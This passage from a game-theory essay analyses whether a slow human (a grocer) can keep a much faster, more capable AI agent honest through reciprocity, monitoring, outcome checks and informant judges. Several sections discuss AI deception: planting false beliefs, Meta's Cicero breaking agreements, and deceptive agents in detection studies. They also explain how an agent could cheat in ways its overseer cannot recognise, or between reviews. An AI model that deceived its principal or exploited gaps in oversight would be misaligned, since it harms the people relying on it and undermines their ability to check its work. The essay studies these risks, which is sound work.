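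If the leader follows a rule with no randomness, the follower learns nothing by seeing the leader's move first, because it could have predicted that move. But many successful strategies forgive at random. Generous tit for tat, for example, always cooperates after cooperation and sometimes after defection. A follower could defect, see whether the leader forgives in the next round, and respond accordingly. LaPorte and colleagues proved that, for the main kinds of equilibrium in games with two actions, this doesn't help the follower as long as the strategies depend only on the previous round.

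They also found equilibria that fail when the strategies have a longer memory. In one example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2.5. Both players cooperate unless somebody has defected in the last two rounds, in which case they cooperate with a probability of about 3/7. If both choose at once, a player who breaks the pattern averages about 2.7 a round until cooperation returns, so neither gains by doing so. A follower can do better by defecting once and then always doing the opposite of what the leader has just done. It gets 5 when the leader cooperates and 2.5 when the leader defects, an average of about 3.6. Random punishment can therefore fail against a partner who can predict it.

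LaPorte and colleagues also simulated a population of players who copied successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. Cooperation was highest when both players always chose at the same time, and it fell as more rounds had a leader and a follower. The opposite happened in Valencia, but the simulation covered only one set of parameters, and its followers could respond only to the leader's current move. The people in Valencia could look back over the whole game, which makes their results a better guide to how people behave.

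Players can also alternate, each responding to the other's most recent move. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) compared this with choosing at the same time, in a game where each player can pay a cost to give the other a larger benefit. When nobody made mistakes, the same strategies sustained cooperation in both versions, and simulated populations cooperated at almost the same rate. When players sometimes made mistakes, they cooperated less if they alternated than if they chose at the same time.

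A player using win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move worked out well and otherwise switches. If two such players choose at once and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. If they alternate, the same mistake leaves them stuck in a cycle of two defections followed by one cooperative move, because they respond to different pairs of moves. In alternating games with mistakes, any strategy that depends only on each player's last move must forgive at random to keep cooperation stable. When b is three times c and players make mistakes 2% of the time, generous tit for tat must forgive about 65% of defections.

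Park and colleagues also studied irregular turns, in which one player might move several times before the other could respond. Cooperation was most likely to evolve when the players strictly alternated. But the irregular turns favoured neither player over time, so the finding is more about unpredictable timing than a lasting difference in speed.

Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, added an environment that the players' actions can improve or damage. For an environment that never changes, they give the same conditions for stable cooperation as Park and colleagues. Let a be the chance that a player cooperates after being cheated, m the chance after both have defected, and g the chance after it has cheated a cooperator. The strategy must always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and it must also satisfy two limits on forgiveness:

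- a ≤ 1 − m·c/(b − c), so that a partner can't gain by always defecting.
- a ≤ 1 − g·c/b, so that a partner can't gain by always doing the opposite of the player's last move.

In the version with a changing environment, cooperating gives the partner b_H when conditions are good and b_L when they are poor. Conditions are good if the last two moves were both cooperative, and poor if the latest move was a defection. If a cooperative move follows a defection, conditions become good with probability η. Now let a and m apply in poor conditions, and let g_H and g_L be the values of g in good and poor conditions. The two limits become:

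- m·b_L/(1 − a + m) ≤ b_H − c
- ηg_H + (1 − η)g_L ≤ (1 − a)b_H/c + [(1 − η)g_L + ηg_H·a](b_H − b_L)/c

The left side of the upper inequality is a constant defector's average payoff, given that its own behaviour keeps conditions poor. The right side is what it would earn from mutual cooperation. If b_H − b_L is at least c, both inequalities hold for any values of a, m and g. Even a player who always cooperates is then safe from cheating, because a cheater loses at least as much from the damage to conditions as it saves by not cooperating.

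In simulations with c = 1, b_H = 2 and b_L = 1.5, players cooperated 48% of the time in the changing environment, 28% when conditions were always good and 13% when they were always poor. Players alternated in all three cases, so the differences are due to the environment and not to taking turns.

Sun and colleagues compared players who took turns with players who moved simultaneously in changing environments. Taking turns generally led to less cooperation, except in environments where a new defection always did damage and a single cooperative move was not very likely to repair it. They suggest that a player who takes turns can gain from defecting while the partner bears more of the damage. An agent that acts thousands of times between the grocer's moves would have many more chances to do this.

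## Can the weaker player tell whether the stronger one is cooperating?

So far the grocer has been slow but well informed. Her Friday records showed everything the agent had done, so the agent could cheat for a while but could never hide it. Now suppose the records are incomplete, or she can't interpret them. Grim trigger and tit for tat both depend on responding to defection, so they don't help her if she can't recognise it.

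### A small chance of getting caught

Let q be the probability that the grocer notices any one defection, and assume for now that she never suspects an honest agent. If she uses grim trigger, an agent that defects once gains T − R immediately. With probability q, it then loses R − P in every later round, and those losses are worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating doesn't pay if

T − R ≤ qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ),

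which we can rearrange as

δ ≥ (T − R)/[(T − R) + q(R − P)].

A stronger player that plans to defect in every round until the weaker player notices faces the same condition, because after each undetected defection it is in the same position as before.

In the running example, the threshold for δ is 1/(1 + q). It is 0.50 if she notices every defection, 0.91 if she notices one in ten and 0.99 if she notices one in a hundred. With daily rounds and a discount rate of 5% a year, δ is 0.99986, so she needs to notice only about one defection in 7,300. At that rate, a player who defected every day would go unnoticed for an average of 20 years. If the players expect the relationship to last only a month, she has to notice at least one defection in 30.

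### Too fast to watch, or too hard to understand

One reason for a low q is that the agent acts far more often than the grocer can check. Suppose she inspects a few actions a year, chosen at random. Her chance of catching any one defection is tiny, but the agent also gains very little from each one. For short rounds of length Δ, the condition is approximately

q/Δ ≥ r(T − R)/(R − P).

The left side is how many times a year she would catch a constant cheater, and in the running example it must be at least 0.05. If the agent becomes a thousand times faster and she makes the same number of checks, q and Δ both fall a thousandfold and the condition doesn't change.

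This works only if any action might be checked. If she can see only what the agent is doing when she looks, she needs to look at unpredictable times, because a Friday review would miss what it did on Tuesday. Random checks also give little protection against a single very high-stakes action. The agent would lose about 40 if she stopped cooperating, so a one-in-a-million chance of detection deters only gains below 0.00004.

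The other reason for a low q is that the grocer may see every action and still not know which ones were defections. If the agent redesigns her whole ordering system, she can read each change without knowing whether it serves her shop or the agent's other customers. This problem is harder to fix, because looking more often doesn't help her understand what she sees.

Let p be the probability that she can recognise a certain kind of cheating at all. If she can, she notices it immediately, and if she can't, she never does. An agent that doesn't know which is true can try it and find out. With probability p it gets T once and P ever after, and otherwise it gets T forever. Cooperation pays at least as well only if

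pδ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running example, p must therefore be at least 1/2, however patient the agent is, whereas a chance of 1 in 7,300 was enough when every defection gave her a new opportunity to notice. A much more intelligent agent may also know in advance which defections she can't recognise, and p is zero for those. By this reasoning, the agent's speed is a much smaller obstacle to reciprocity than the gap in understanding.

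### What false alarms cost

A grocer who responds to every bad forecast will sometimes punish an honest agent. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel. Its members, like Sannikov and Skrzypacz's firms, see only a market price, which can drop because a member overproduced or because demand was weak. The firms hold back output until the price falls below an agreed trigger, then produce as much as they would without a cartel. After a fixed number of periods, they return to the agreement.

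In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war, and the firms know this. They still have to carry out each price war, because if they excused low prices, every firm would have a reason to overproduce.

Suppose the grocer runs a weekly test that raises an alarm in 2% of honest weeks and 10% of weeks in which the agent cheats. After an alarm, both sides defect for a fixed period, then resume trading. By the earlier calculation for false alarms, the agent must lose at least 25 points in weekly payoffs from each alarm, which takes 17 weeks of mutual defection. Honest partners will have a false alarm after an average of 50 weeks of trade. They therefore spend about a quarter of their time defecting although neither has cheated, and each averages 2.5 points a week instead of 3.

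The weaker player can do better by demanding stronger evidence before she punishes, and then punishing for longer. If the test raises an alarm in 0.1% of honest weeks and 2% of dishonest ones, the punishment has to last 58 weeks. But a false alarm comes only about once in 19 years of trade, and both players average a payoff of 2.89.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) showed in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* that the best symmetric arrangements in Green and Porter's model can work with only two output levels and two sets of prices, which determine when the firms switch from one level to the other. The weaker player therefore has less trouble carrying out a good punishment rule than getting evidence worth acting on. The agent loses as much from false alarms as the grocer does, so if it intends to be honest, it has a reason to make its work easier for her to check.

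### Thinking one step further

The grocer's evidence also depends on what the agent wants her to believe. Some models of strategic reasoning assign each player a depth of reasoning. The shallowest players react to what happens. Players one level up try to work out what kind of reactive player they face, players at the next level work out what those players believe, and so on. In these models, no player can correctly represent a partner who reasons more deeply, so a deeper player can plant a false belief that the shallower one cannot recognize as false.

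Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, simulated this in a 12-round game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver some share of one unit of money. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver believes it faces one of two kinds of sender. One kind starts with very low offers and raises them after a refusal, so the receiver earns more by refusing at first. The other makes random offers that refusals don't affect, so the receiver should accept every offer.

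A sender that can simulate this reasoning first behaves like a random sender, then offers very little once the receiver has stopped refusing. It kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, and the receiver never changed its mind.

The receiver can protect itself without understanding the trick. Alon and colleagues had it run two checks on each kind of sender it knows about. It checks whether that kind would plausibly produce this pattern of offers, and whether the receiver's own total earnings are in the range it should expect. If no known kind passes, the receiver concludes that it faces a sender it can't model and refuses every offer for the rest of the game. Refusing hurts both players, and the deeper sender can foresee it. In one setting, the threat of refusal reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

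But a smaller gap doesn't always mean that the receiver earns more. Against one of the deceptive senders, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no protection. Strict settings also led the receiver to reject senders that really were random, and no setting was best against every sender. The rule limits the receiver's losses, but a sender that knows the rule can still gain some advantage by deceiving it.

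A receiver that reasons more deeply can instead misjudge simpler senders. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) used the same game to study a receiver that expects trickery. It did well against the deceptive sender, but it needed an average of five rounds to recognise a random one, compared with two for the simpler receiver. It did badly against the simplest senders, which would have raised their offers after a refusal. It mistook their low offers for random ones and accepted most of them, so it never saw the evidence that would have corrected its mistake.

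The check on earnings is the useful part for the grocer, because she can apply it even if she never works out how the agent is exploiting her. She can estimate what an honest supplier would deliver and leave if her results fall well short of that. For this to work, her estimate must be reliable and the agent must believe she would leave.

### Can people spot a deceptive AI?

Several recent experiments have tested how well people or AI judges detect deception in conversation. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) ran a detective game at an Italian science festival. Players questioned two AI agents about an incident such as a hacked email account. One agent had to tell the truth, and the other was allowed to lie. Players could ask each agent up to four questions before deciding which one to shut off.

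Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Those who asked all eight questions did no better than average. Players who directly accused an agent were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't, perhaps because the accusers had already made up their minds.

The agents' answers contained clues to which one was deceptive. The deceptive agent hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful one, and asked the player questions three times as often. A simple statistical classifier using answer length and a few such features picked the right agent 75.6% of the time. But Candussio and colleagues trained the classifier on games with known answers, and most festival visitors had no such training. The model, GPT-4.1, is also well behind those of late 2026, and a result from three scripted scenarios may not hold for GPT-4.1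 or newer models in ordinary use.

People may improve with practice. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) followed middle-school pupils who tried to identify an AI player in a group game. The odds of a correct vote rose by about a fifth with each round, and were about 50% higher on the second day. But the pupils were learning to recognise an AI, which is a different skill from telling whether one is lying.

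In the party game Mafia, a secret minority tries to avoid exposure while the others vote on whom to eliminate. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) had GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of 35 games between AI agents and 28 games between people. It named at least one of the two mafia members in 52% of the AI transcripts and 59% of the human ones. Random guesses would have succeeded about 38% and 40% of the time. The paper concludes that the AI agents deceive better than people, but the gap is small, and the AI players wrote about 110 words per message while the people wrote six, so the transcripts differed in much more than how well the players lied.

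In a repeated game, a player can retaliate after recognising a betrayal, so reciprocity doesn't require detecting a lie as it is told. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so a broken promise soon becomes obvious. *AI Deception* (2023) describes how Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing system built by Meta, broke agreements with human players. In one game it attacked a player with whom it had a non-aggression agreement. The player hadn't seen the betrayal coming, but easily recognised it afterwards and asked why.

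### Judging the agent by its results

The grocer can do something similar with her forecasts, because she eventually finds out what her customers bought. Suppose an honest forecast is close to actual sales on 80% of days and an outdated one on 60%. She can't learn much from a single miss. But if she counts for 100 days and accuses the agent when 69 or fewer forecasts were close, she will catch about 97% of agents that always send outdated forecasts and wrongly accuse fewer than 1% of honest ones. She doesn't need to know how the agent makes its forecasts. The hundred-day wait does little harm in a long relationship, where the longest safe reaction lag was 13.9 years.

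Smaller amounts of cheating take much longer to detect. If the difference in accuracy is a tenth as large, the weaker player needs about a hundred times as many days to notice it. She can therefore learn more from results about whether the arrangement is worth keeping than about whether the stronger player is completely honest.

In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students discussed five science and reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for answers that the experimenters had assigned. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. When an assistant that was always wrong disagreed with a student, it persuaded the student 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. It still persuaded 61% of them on the last question, which they had felt unsure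 about.

Across the series of experiments, which also included final questions that people felt sure about, people trusted accurate assistants more than ones that were always wrong only when people learned the correct answers. With this feedback, accurate assistants persuaded people 67% of the time and inaccurate ones 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%.

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback this prompt and clear may be unusual. People often ask AI systems about things they can't check, and the results of financial or career advice arrive late and have many causes. The grocer gets good feedback on her forecasts, but if the agent sold her sales records after promising to keep them private, she would see no sign of it in her shop.

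The students were also poor at telling error from intent. Those with the always-wrong assistant rated accidental error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale, although the experimenters had told it to mislead them. Reciprocity can still work without this distinction. If the grocer responds to bad results whatever their cause, the agent has a reason to avoid both dishonesty and carelessness. But she will also punish honest failures more often, as Green and Porter's firms do.

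### Reports from other agents

If the grocer can't understand the agent's work, another capable agent might check it for her. In Kinateder's three-player example, a quick observer is valuable when one player sees events late. An observer that understands more than the grocer could help her in the same way, as long as its reports are accurate and she believes them.

Some results are encouraging. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) used part of Cicero to flag Diplomacy proposals that were likely to be deceptive, so the technology that makes an AI a strong negotiator can also help the player it negotiates with. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five AI judges single statements from Werewolf, a game much like Mafia, played by 12 AI models. The judges distinguished wolves from ordinary villagers with 61% to 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. However, they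 were identifying roles, which is different from detecting lies because wolves can tell the truth and villagers can be wrong, and the study did not check whether the statements were true.

The average payoff derived earlier, 3 − 2/(k − 1), roughly shows how much such accuracy helps. Here k is the probability of an alarm after cheating divided by its probability after honest behaviour. A judge that is right 70% of the time in both cases has a k of about 2.3. If the grocer relied on one such verdict each round, the players could average only about 1.5. At 61% accuracy, k is below 2 and cooperation fails.

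Several judges can do better than one. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right 84% of the time, and the average payoff rises to about 2.5. But judges built from similar models may make the same mistakes, in which case the extra verdicts add little. *WOLF* (2025) also cites several earlier studies in which AI models lied convincingly but were poor at detecting lies.

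An informant also has its own interests. It might falsely accuse the agent to win the grocer's business, or keep quiet because it gains from what the agent is doing. She can test it on past cases where she knows the answer, which is easier than judging the agent's work herself. But she can't be sure it will be as honest when the stakes are higher.

An accurate informant helps people only if they listen to it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) compared people who had help from a lie-detecting model with the model on its own. The score was the chance of rating a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth, so guessing would score 0.5. An accurate model scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its verdicts and made the final decision scored 0.76. With a poor model, which scored 0.54 alone, people scored 0.57. People followed both models to some extent, but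 they lost much of the benefit of the good one by overruling it.

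## What if the two players value the future differently?

Most of the figures so far are based on both players discounting the future at 5% per calendar year. For an agent that runs a thousand times faster than the grocer, 5% could be far too low or somewhat too high. The agent's true rate affects how often the grocer has to check on it and which of them gets more from the arrangement.

### Calendar time and experienced time

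The speed ratio, s, is the number of subjective years the agent experiences for each one the grocer does. If the agent discounts by calendar time, s doesn't affect its discount rate. If it discounts by subjective time, at a rate of ρ per subjective year, its rate per calendar year is ρs. With ρ at 5% and s at 1,000, the calendar rate is 50 per year, so a payoff a week away counts for 38% as much as the same payoff now.

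In the running example, the longest safe reaction lag is (ln 2)/r. Discounting by experience divides it by s.

| Speed ratio | Longest safe lag, calendar discounting | Longest safe lag, experience discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 years | 13.9 years |
| 30 | 13.9 years | 5.5 months |
| 1,000 | 13.9 years | 5 days |
| 10,000,000 | 13.9 years | 44 seconds |

At a ratio of 1,000, Friday reviews no longer deter an agent that discounts by experience. Reviews at random moments still could if they came at least once every 7.3 days on average, compared with once every 20 years at the lower rate. With daily trades, the grocer would have to notice about one defection in seven instead of one in 7,300. Losing 2 a year forever would have a present value of only 0.04 to the agent, compared with 40 at the lower rate, so the threat to stop cooperating would deter only tiny thefts.

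### How large could the speed ratio be?

The 10 million in the table is a ratio between hardware components. A processor runs through about a billion cycles a second, while a neuron can fire about a hundred times. But a computer may need a great many cycles to do what a brain does in one step.

Writing speed gives a much lower figure. A language model that produces 75 words a second, as many commercial systems roughly do, writes 30 times faster than a person speaks. On specialised chips, some models run more than ten times faster still, which puts the ratio in the hundreds. This is only a rough guide, because a model may write pages of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a person sees at a glance. Running a thousand copies can get a thousand times as much work done, but it doesn't make the wait until next Friday any longer for each copy.

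Physical processes also limit what a fast agent can do. Moving a machine 100 times faster takes 10,000 times as much kinetic energy, and the agent can't speed up the grocer's deliveries or customers. These limits may reduce how much the agent can gain by cheating between reviews, but they don't make it more patient. If the agent discounts the future by the time it experiences and keeps running while it waits, slow deliveries make its impatience matter more. At a speed ratio of 1,000, it experiences a one-week delivery as a wait of 19 years.

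### Which kind of discounting is more likely?

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, gives one reason to expect agents to discount by experienced time rather than clock time. Designers often multiply future rewards by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. Those 69 steps take 69 seconds for an agent that acts every second and more than a year for one that acts every week. An agent that kept valuing rewards this way would become more impatient whenever its owners made it faster. The same might be true of a simulated human mind, if it found waiting as unpleasant as people do. At 1,000 times human speed, a month would feel like 83 years.

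But the discount factor is part of the training method, and the trained agent need not value the future the same way. If its goal concerns the state of the world, it has no reason to discount according to how much time it experiences. An agent whose goal is for the shop to be profitable in ten years has the same goal whether those years feel like ten or ten thousand. It might still discount for the risk that the shop will close or that its owners will replace it, but those risks depend mainly on how much calendar time passes. Such an agent could easily be more patient than the grocer, who has bills to pay and a limited lifespan.

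Many agents also run only when somebody calls on them. One that runs for a minute a day at a thousand times human speed gets about 250 subjective days a year, fewer than the grocer gets. So a fast agent isn't necessarily very impatient, even if it discounts by experience. Calendar discounting seems the better assumption for agents with long-term goals about the world. Experience discounting seems better for systems that count steps, though the grocer may not know which kind she is dealing with.

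### Paying an impatient player to stay honest

If the grocer's agent is impatient, she can keep it honest by giving it a larger share. If the agent earns u each year from the arrangement, the reaction-lag condition becomes e^(−rL) ≥ (T − u)/(T − P). With Friday reviews and a discount rate of 50 per year, u has to be at least 3.47. She could provide this by letting the agent defect openly 23% of the time, which would leave her 2.30 a year.

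Firms that fix prices can make up for one firm's impatience by giving it a larger share of the market, at the patient firm's expense. Suppose two firms collude, and one that undercuts the other takes the whole market's profit for one period and earns nothing afterwards. A firm with a constant share a and a discount factor δ stays in the cartel if a/(1 − δ) is at least 1, so it needs a share of at least 1 − δ. Both firms can get the share they need if their discount factors average at least 1/2. A firm with a discount factor of 0.2 can therefore collude with one at 0.9, as long as the impatient firm has between 80% and 90% of the market. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* (Obara and Zincenko, 2017) proves that in this kind of price competition, collusion is possible if and only if the average discount factor exceeds a threshold.

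### Trading early payoffs for later ones

Unequal patience also allows the trades across time that Lehrer and Pauzner studied. Players who discount at the same rate gain nothing from such trades, because repeating a game only lets them average its payoffs.

Suppose two players share an income of 1 a year. The impatient player has a discount rate of 1 per year, and the patient player has a rate of 0.1. They agree the impatient player will take everything for the first year and the patient player everything after that. To compare these income streams, we can convert each into a normalised payoff, the constant yearly income the player would value as much as the stream.

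- The impatient player gets 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63.
- The patient player gets e^(−0.1), or 0.90.

The two players never receive more than 1 a year between them, but their normalised payoffs add up to 1.54. An even split would give them 0.5 each. The total is higher because the less patient player receives the income first and the more patient player receives it later. If both had a discount rate of 1, the second player's payoff would fall to 0.37 and the total to exactly 1. With the original rates, the total is highest if they switch after about 2.6 years, when the payoffs are 0.92 and 0.77.

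The trade is more complicated if the players can't split the income or draw lots for it. Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, studied two such players sharing a series of indivisible prizes. When the patient player's discount factor was at least 1/2, a tiny change in that player's payoff could cause a jump in the other's maximum payoff. They point out that it isn't obvious how the players would bargain over such a set of options.

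### Why the trade can collapse

In this example, the impatient player gets nothing after the first year. The plan can still work if a contract binds that player or if it has no alternative. But in the prisoner's dilemma a player can always secure a payoff of 1 by defecting, so it won't accept 0 forever. The patient player can foresee this and has no reason to give up the first year's income, so the plan fails even though both players would have gained from it.

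Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, states that what remains of a workable plan must give each player at least its minmax payoff at every date, not just at the start. Lehrer and Pauzner proved that, for two players who see each other's actions, this condition determines which payoffs are sustainable as both become very patient and the ratio of their discount rates stays fixed. Sugaya extended the result to players who see only noisy public signals, provided that the signals show which player is more likely to have cheated.

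The grocer and the agent can meet this condition if the impatient side still has something to lose. Suppose the agent's discount rate is 1 and the grocer's is 0.1. For the first year, the agent defects openly while she cooperates, so it gets 5 a year and she gets 0. They then switch to the lottery described earlier with the roles reversed, which pays her 4.2 a year and the agent 1.2. The agent's normalised payoff is 3.60 and hers is 3.80, so both do better than the 3 they would get from constant mutual cooperation. In the second phase, the agent gains only 0.2 a year by staying in the arrangement, but that is enough to deter it from defecting as long as she reviews the records at least every seven weeks.

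If the agent is more patient, the grocer takes the large early payoffs and the agent takes most of the later ones. This deal is easier to enforce than the reverse, because the grocer is the one with little left to lose by cheating, and the agent notices within a second if she does. A grocer who accepts the deal does well by her own standards, but the agent ends up with nearly all the gains in the long run.

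These trades have limits even when the two rates are very different. *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2019) shows that both players can come close to their individual maximums if cheating is not a concern. In the running example, both could average almost 5. But no pair of discount factors makes that an equilibrium, because giving the patient player almost 5 later would leave the impatient one with less than 1. By the paper's method, the impatient player can still get almost 5, but the patient player can get at most 4.33.

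All of this assumes that both players are patient enough in absolute terms. *Equilibrium restoration in a class of tolerant strategies* (Balanquit, 2010) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which one player is too impatient to cooperate under grim trigger. Letting that player defect for a few rounds at the start doesn't help, because it faces the same temptation once the cooperative phase begins, and its earlier gains give it no reason to resist.

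Rewarding the impatient player at regular intervals can work. In Balanquit's simplest scheme, the impatient player alternates between defecting and cooperating while the patient one always cooperates. Whenever the impatient player has to cooperate, it is allowed to defect in the next round. With the running payoffs, this lowers the discount factor it needs from 0.50 to 0.37. The patient player needs at least 0.84, because it gets 0 in every other round. In some price-fixing models, impatient firms also get more early on, but their advantage shrinks gradually. In Liu (2024), *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, they start with the largest market share and give it up over time to the patient firms.

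### Do people make these trades?

In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) tested this with 204 people at Princeton. In each round, a pair could coordinate on one of two outcomes, which paid 6 points to one player and 1 to the other. If they failed, both got 0. Each person played ten repeated games with randomly chosen partners, and the pair could chat before each game.

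The experimenters varied players' patience by giving each player a separate chance, after every round, that later rounds would count towards their earnings. Players kept choosing in blocks of 12 rounds without knowing whether their rounds still counted, so nobody lost a partner halfway through. The table shows what pairs did in the first 12 rounds of their last five games.

| Chance that the next round counts | Took turns | Traded across time | Did something else |
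|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| 30% and 30% | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| 40% and 30% | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| 90% and 30% | 1% | 93% | 6% |

When one player was much more patient, nearly every pair gave the impatient player the 6 points for the first two or three rounds and the patient player the 6 points after that. Giving the impatient player two rounds would have maximised the total of their normalised payoffs, but 70% of the pairs who traded chose three.

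Both players gained from either version. If they had taken turns, with the impatient player going first, the impatient player could have expected 6.9 points and the patient one 33.7. With a switch after three rounds, the figures are 8.4 and 46.5.

A small difference in patience also helped players agree on who would get the first high payoff. When both players had a 30% chance, each wanted to go first, and 10% of their conversations ended without an agreement. When one had a 40% chance, fewer than 1% did. Most of these pairs let the less patient player go first, and coordination failed less often.

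The experiment shows that people can find and agree on these trades, but it hardly tests whether players keep to them when tempted to break them. In this game, a player who has already had the early payoffs gains nothing immediately by breaking the agreement, because refusing to coordinate pays 0 and going along with the partner pays 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, breaking the agreement would bring an immediate gain. In the games with one patient and one impatient player, Agranov and colleagues saw nobody break an agreed trade, so they couldn't observe how a partner would have responded.

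### Patience as bargaining power

The grocer and the agent still have to choose among the many arrangements they could sustain. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analysed two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. If a player rejects an offer, both have to wait for the next.

Let x be the first player's share when it makes the proposal, and y the second player's share when that player does. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so x = 1 − δ₂y and y = 1 − δ₁x. Solving these gives

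x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of proposing first disappears and the first player's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two players' discount rates. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) concludes that being more patient always benefits a player in this model.

If the grocer and the agent both discount at 5% per calendar year, they split the gains evenly. If the agent instead discounts at 5% per subjective year and runs a thousand times faster, it gets 0.1%. If it discounts at 0.5% per calendar year, it gets 91%. The agent could be a thousand times faster in all three cases, so we can infer very little from its speed about who will get more.

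The prediction depends on details of the model. If the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and share a discount factor above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. If each round of haggling has a fixed cost instead of a percentage cost, the player with the lower cost gets everything, or everything except an amount equal to its own cost for one round. An agent with almost no haggling cost would do very well under that rule, however impatient it was.

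Patience gives people a modest advantage. In *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024), 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, bargained over $50. Each rejection delayed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month, and carried a 25% chance of ending the game with no deal. The players with the shorter delay did significantly better, but their average advantage was less than 3.5% of the total. About half of the opening offers were equal splits.

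The small effect isn't strong evidence against Rubinstein's model. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the formula predicts that the player with the weekly delay will get only about half a percentage point more when proposing first than the other player would when proposing first. The risk that the game would end, which was the same for both, matters far more than a few weeks' delay. Much of the students' impatience also seems to have been about getting money that day. When everybody had to wait an extra week, the advantage was no longer significant.

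Rubinstein's players are bound by the division they agree on, but the grocer and the agent have no contract. If the agent discounts by experience, bargaining might leave it with 0.1% of the gains, and it would then cheat as soon as she finished a review. The amount she can keep depends on how often she checks. If she reviews every Friday, she has to let the agent have 3.47 a year and gets 2.30 herself. If she checked every day, she could limit the agent to about 1.21 and keep 4.20.

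## Who gains when one side can respond faster?

In Rubinstein's bargaining model, an agent's speed affects its share only if it also makes the agent impatient. But being able to respond first can be an advantage in itself, and economists have studied how much shops gain from it when they set prices at different speeds. Shops that cooperate by keeping prices high, as the price-fixing firms in earlier examples did, benefit at their customers' expense.

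### Speed, commitment, or both

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, modelled two firms, only one of which has fast pricing software. Each period goes like this:

1. Both firms set a price at the same moment. The slow firm must keep its price until the period ends.
2. After a lag, the fast firm sees the slow firm's price and can change its own.
3. When the next period starts, the slow firm can change its price again.

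The fast firm's speed advantage is the fraction of time between the slow firm's price changes that remains after the fast firm has reacted. If the slow firm changes its price once an hour and the fast firm can do so every 15 minutes, the advantage is 3/4. One repricing service advertises a reaction time of 90 seconds, which would give an advantage of 0.975 against the same hourly rival. Only the first reaction matters, because the slow firm's price then stays the same until its next change. Faster software could therefore add at most 0.025.

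The fast firm may also have committed itself to a pricing rule that its software follows automatically and its managers rewrite only occasionally. Brown and MacKay assume that the slow firm knows the rule but cares only about its profit in the current period. This rules out ordinary collusion, because the threat of a price war next period wouldn't deter the slow firm.

In their main example, neither firm has costs, and each sells 1 − 0.75 × (its own price) + 0.5 × (its rival's price). The table shows what happens when the fast firm can react instantly, commit itself almost permanently, or do both. The last row shows the prices that would maximise the firms' combined profit.

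| | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's profit | Slow firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither advantage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Speed and commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Collusion | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A firm with commitment but no speed advantage has to fix its price in advance. It charges more than 1 because it knows that its rival will then charge more too, but the rival undercuts it and gains more. A firm with only a speed advantage gains more than its rival, because it can undercut the slow firm's price, which is fixed for the period. Both firms still earn more than they would by choosing prices simultaneously. Speed alone couldn't benefit both players in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to whatever the other player does.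 Here each firm's best price rises with the other's, so the slow firm has a reason to raise its own.

In the fourth case, the fast firm's rule is to charge 1.93 as long as the slow firm charges 2.15, and otherwise to switch instantly to whatever price is most profitable against the slow firm's. If the slow firm abandons 2.15, its most profitable price is 1.14. The fast firm then charges 1.05, and the slow firm earns 0.76. It earns the same 0.76 by charging 2.15, so it has no reason to charge anything else, and the fast firm keeps nearly all the extra profit. Brown and MacKay call this a coercive equilibrium.

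Without commitment, the plan would fail. Once the slow firm had set its price at 2.15, the fast firm could cut its own price to 1.38 and earn 1.44 instead of 1.21. If the slow firm expected this, it would not charge 2.15.

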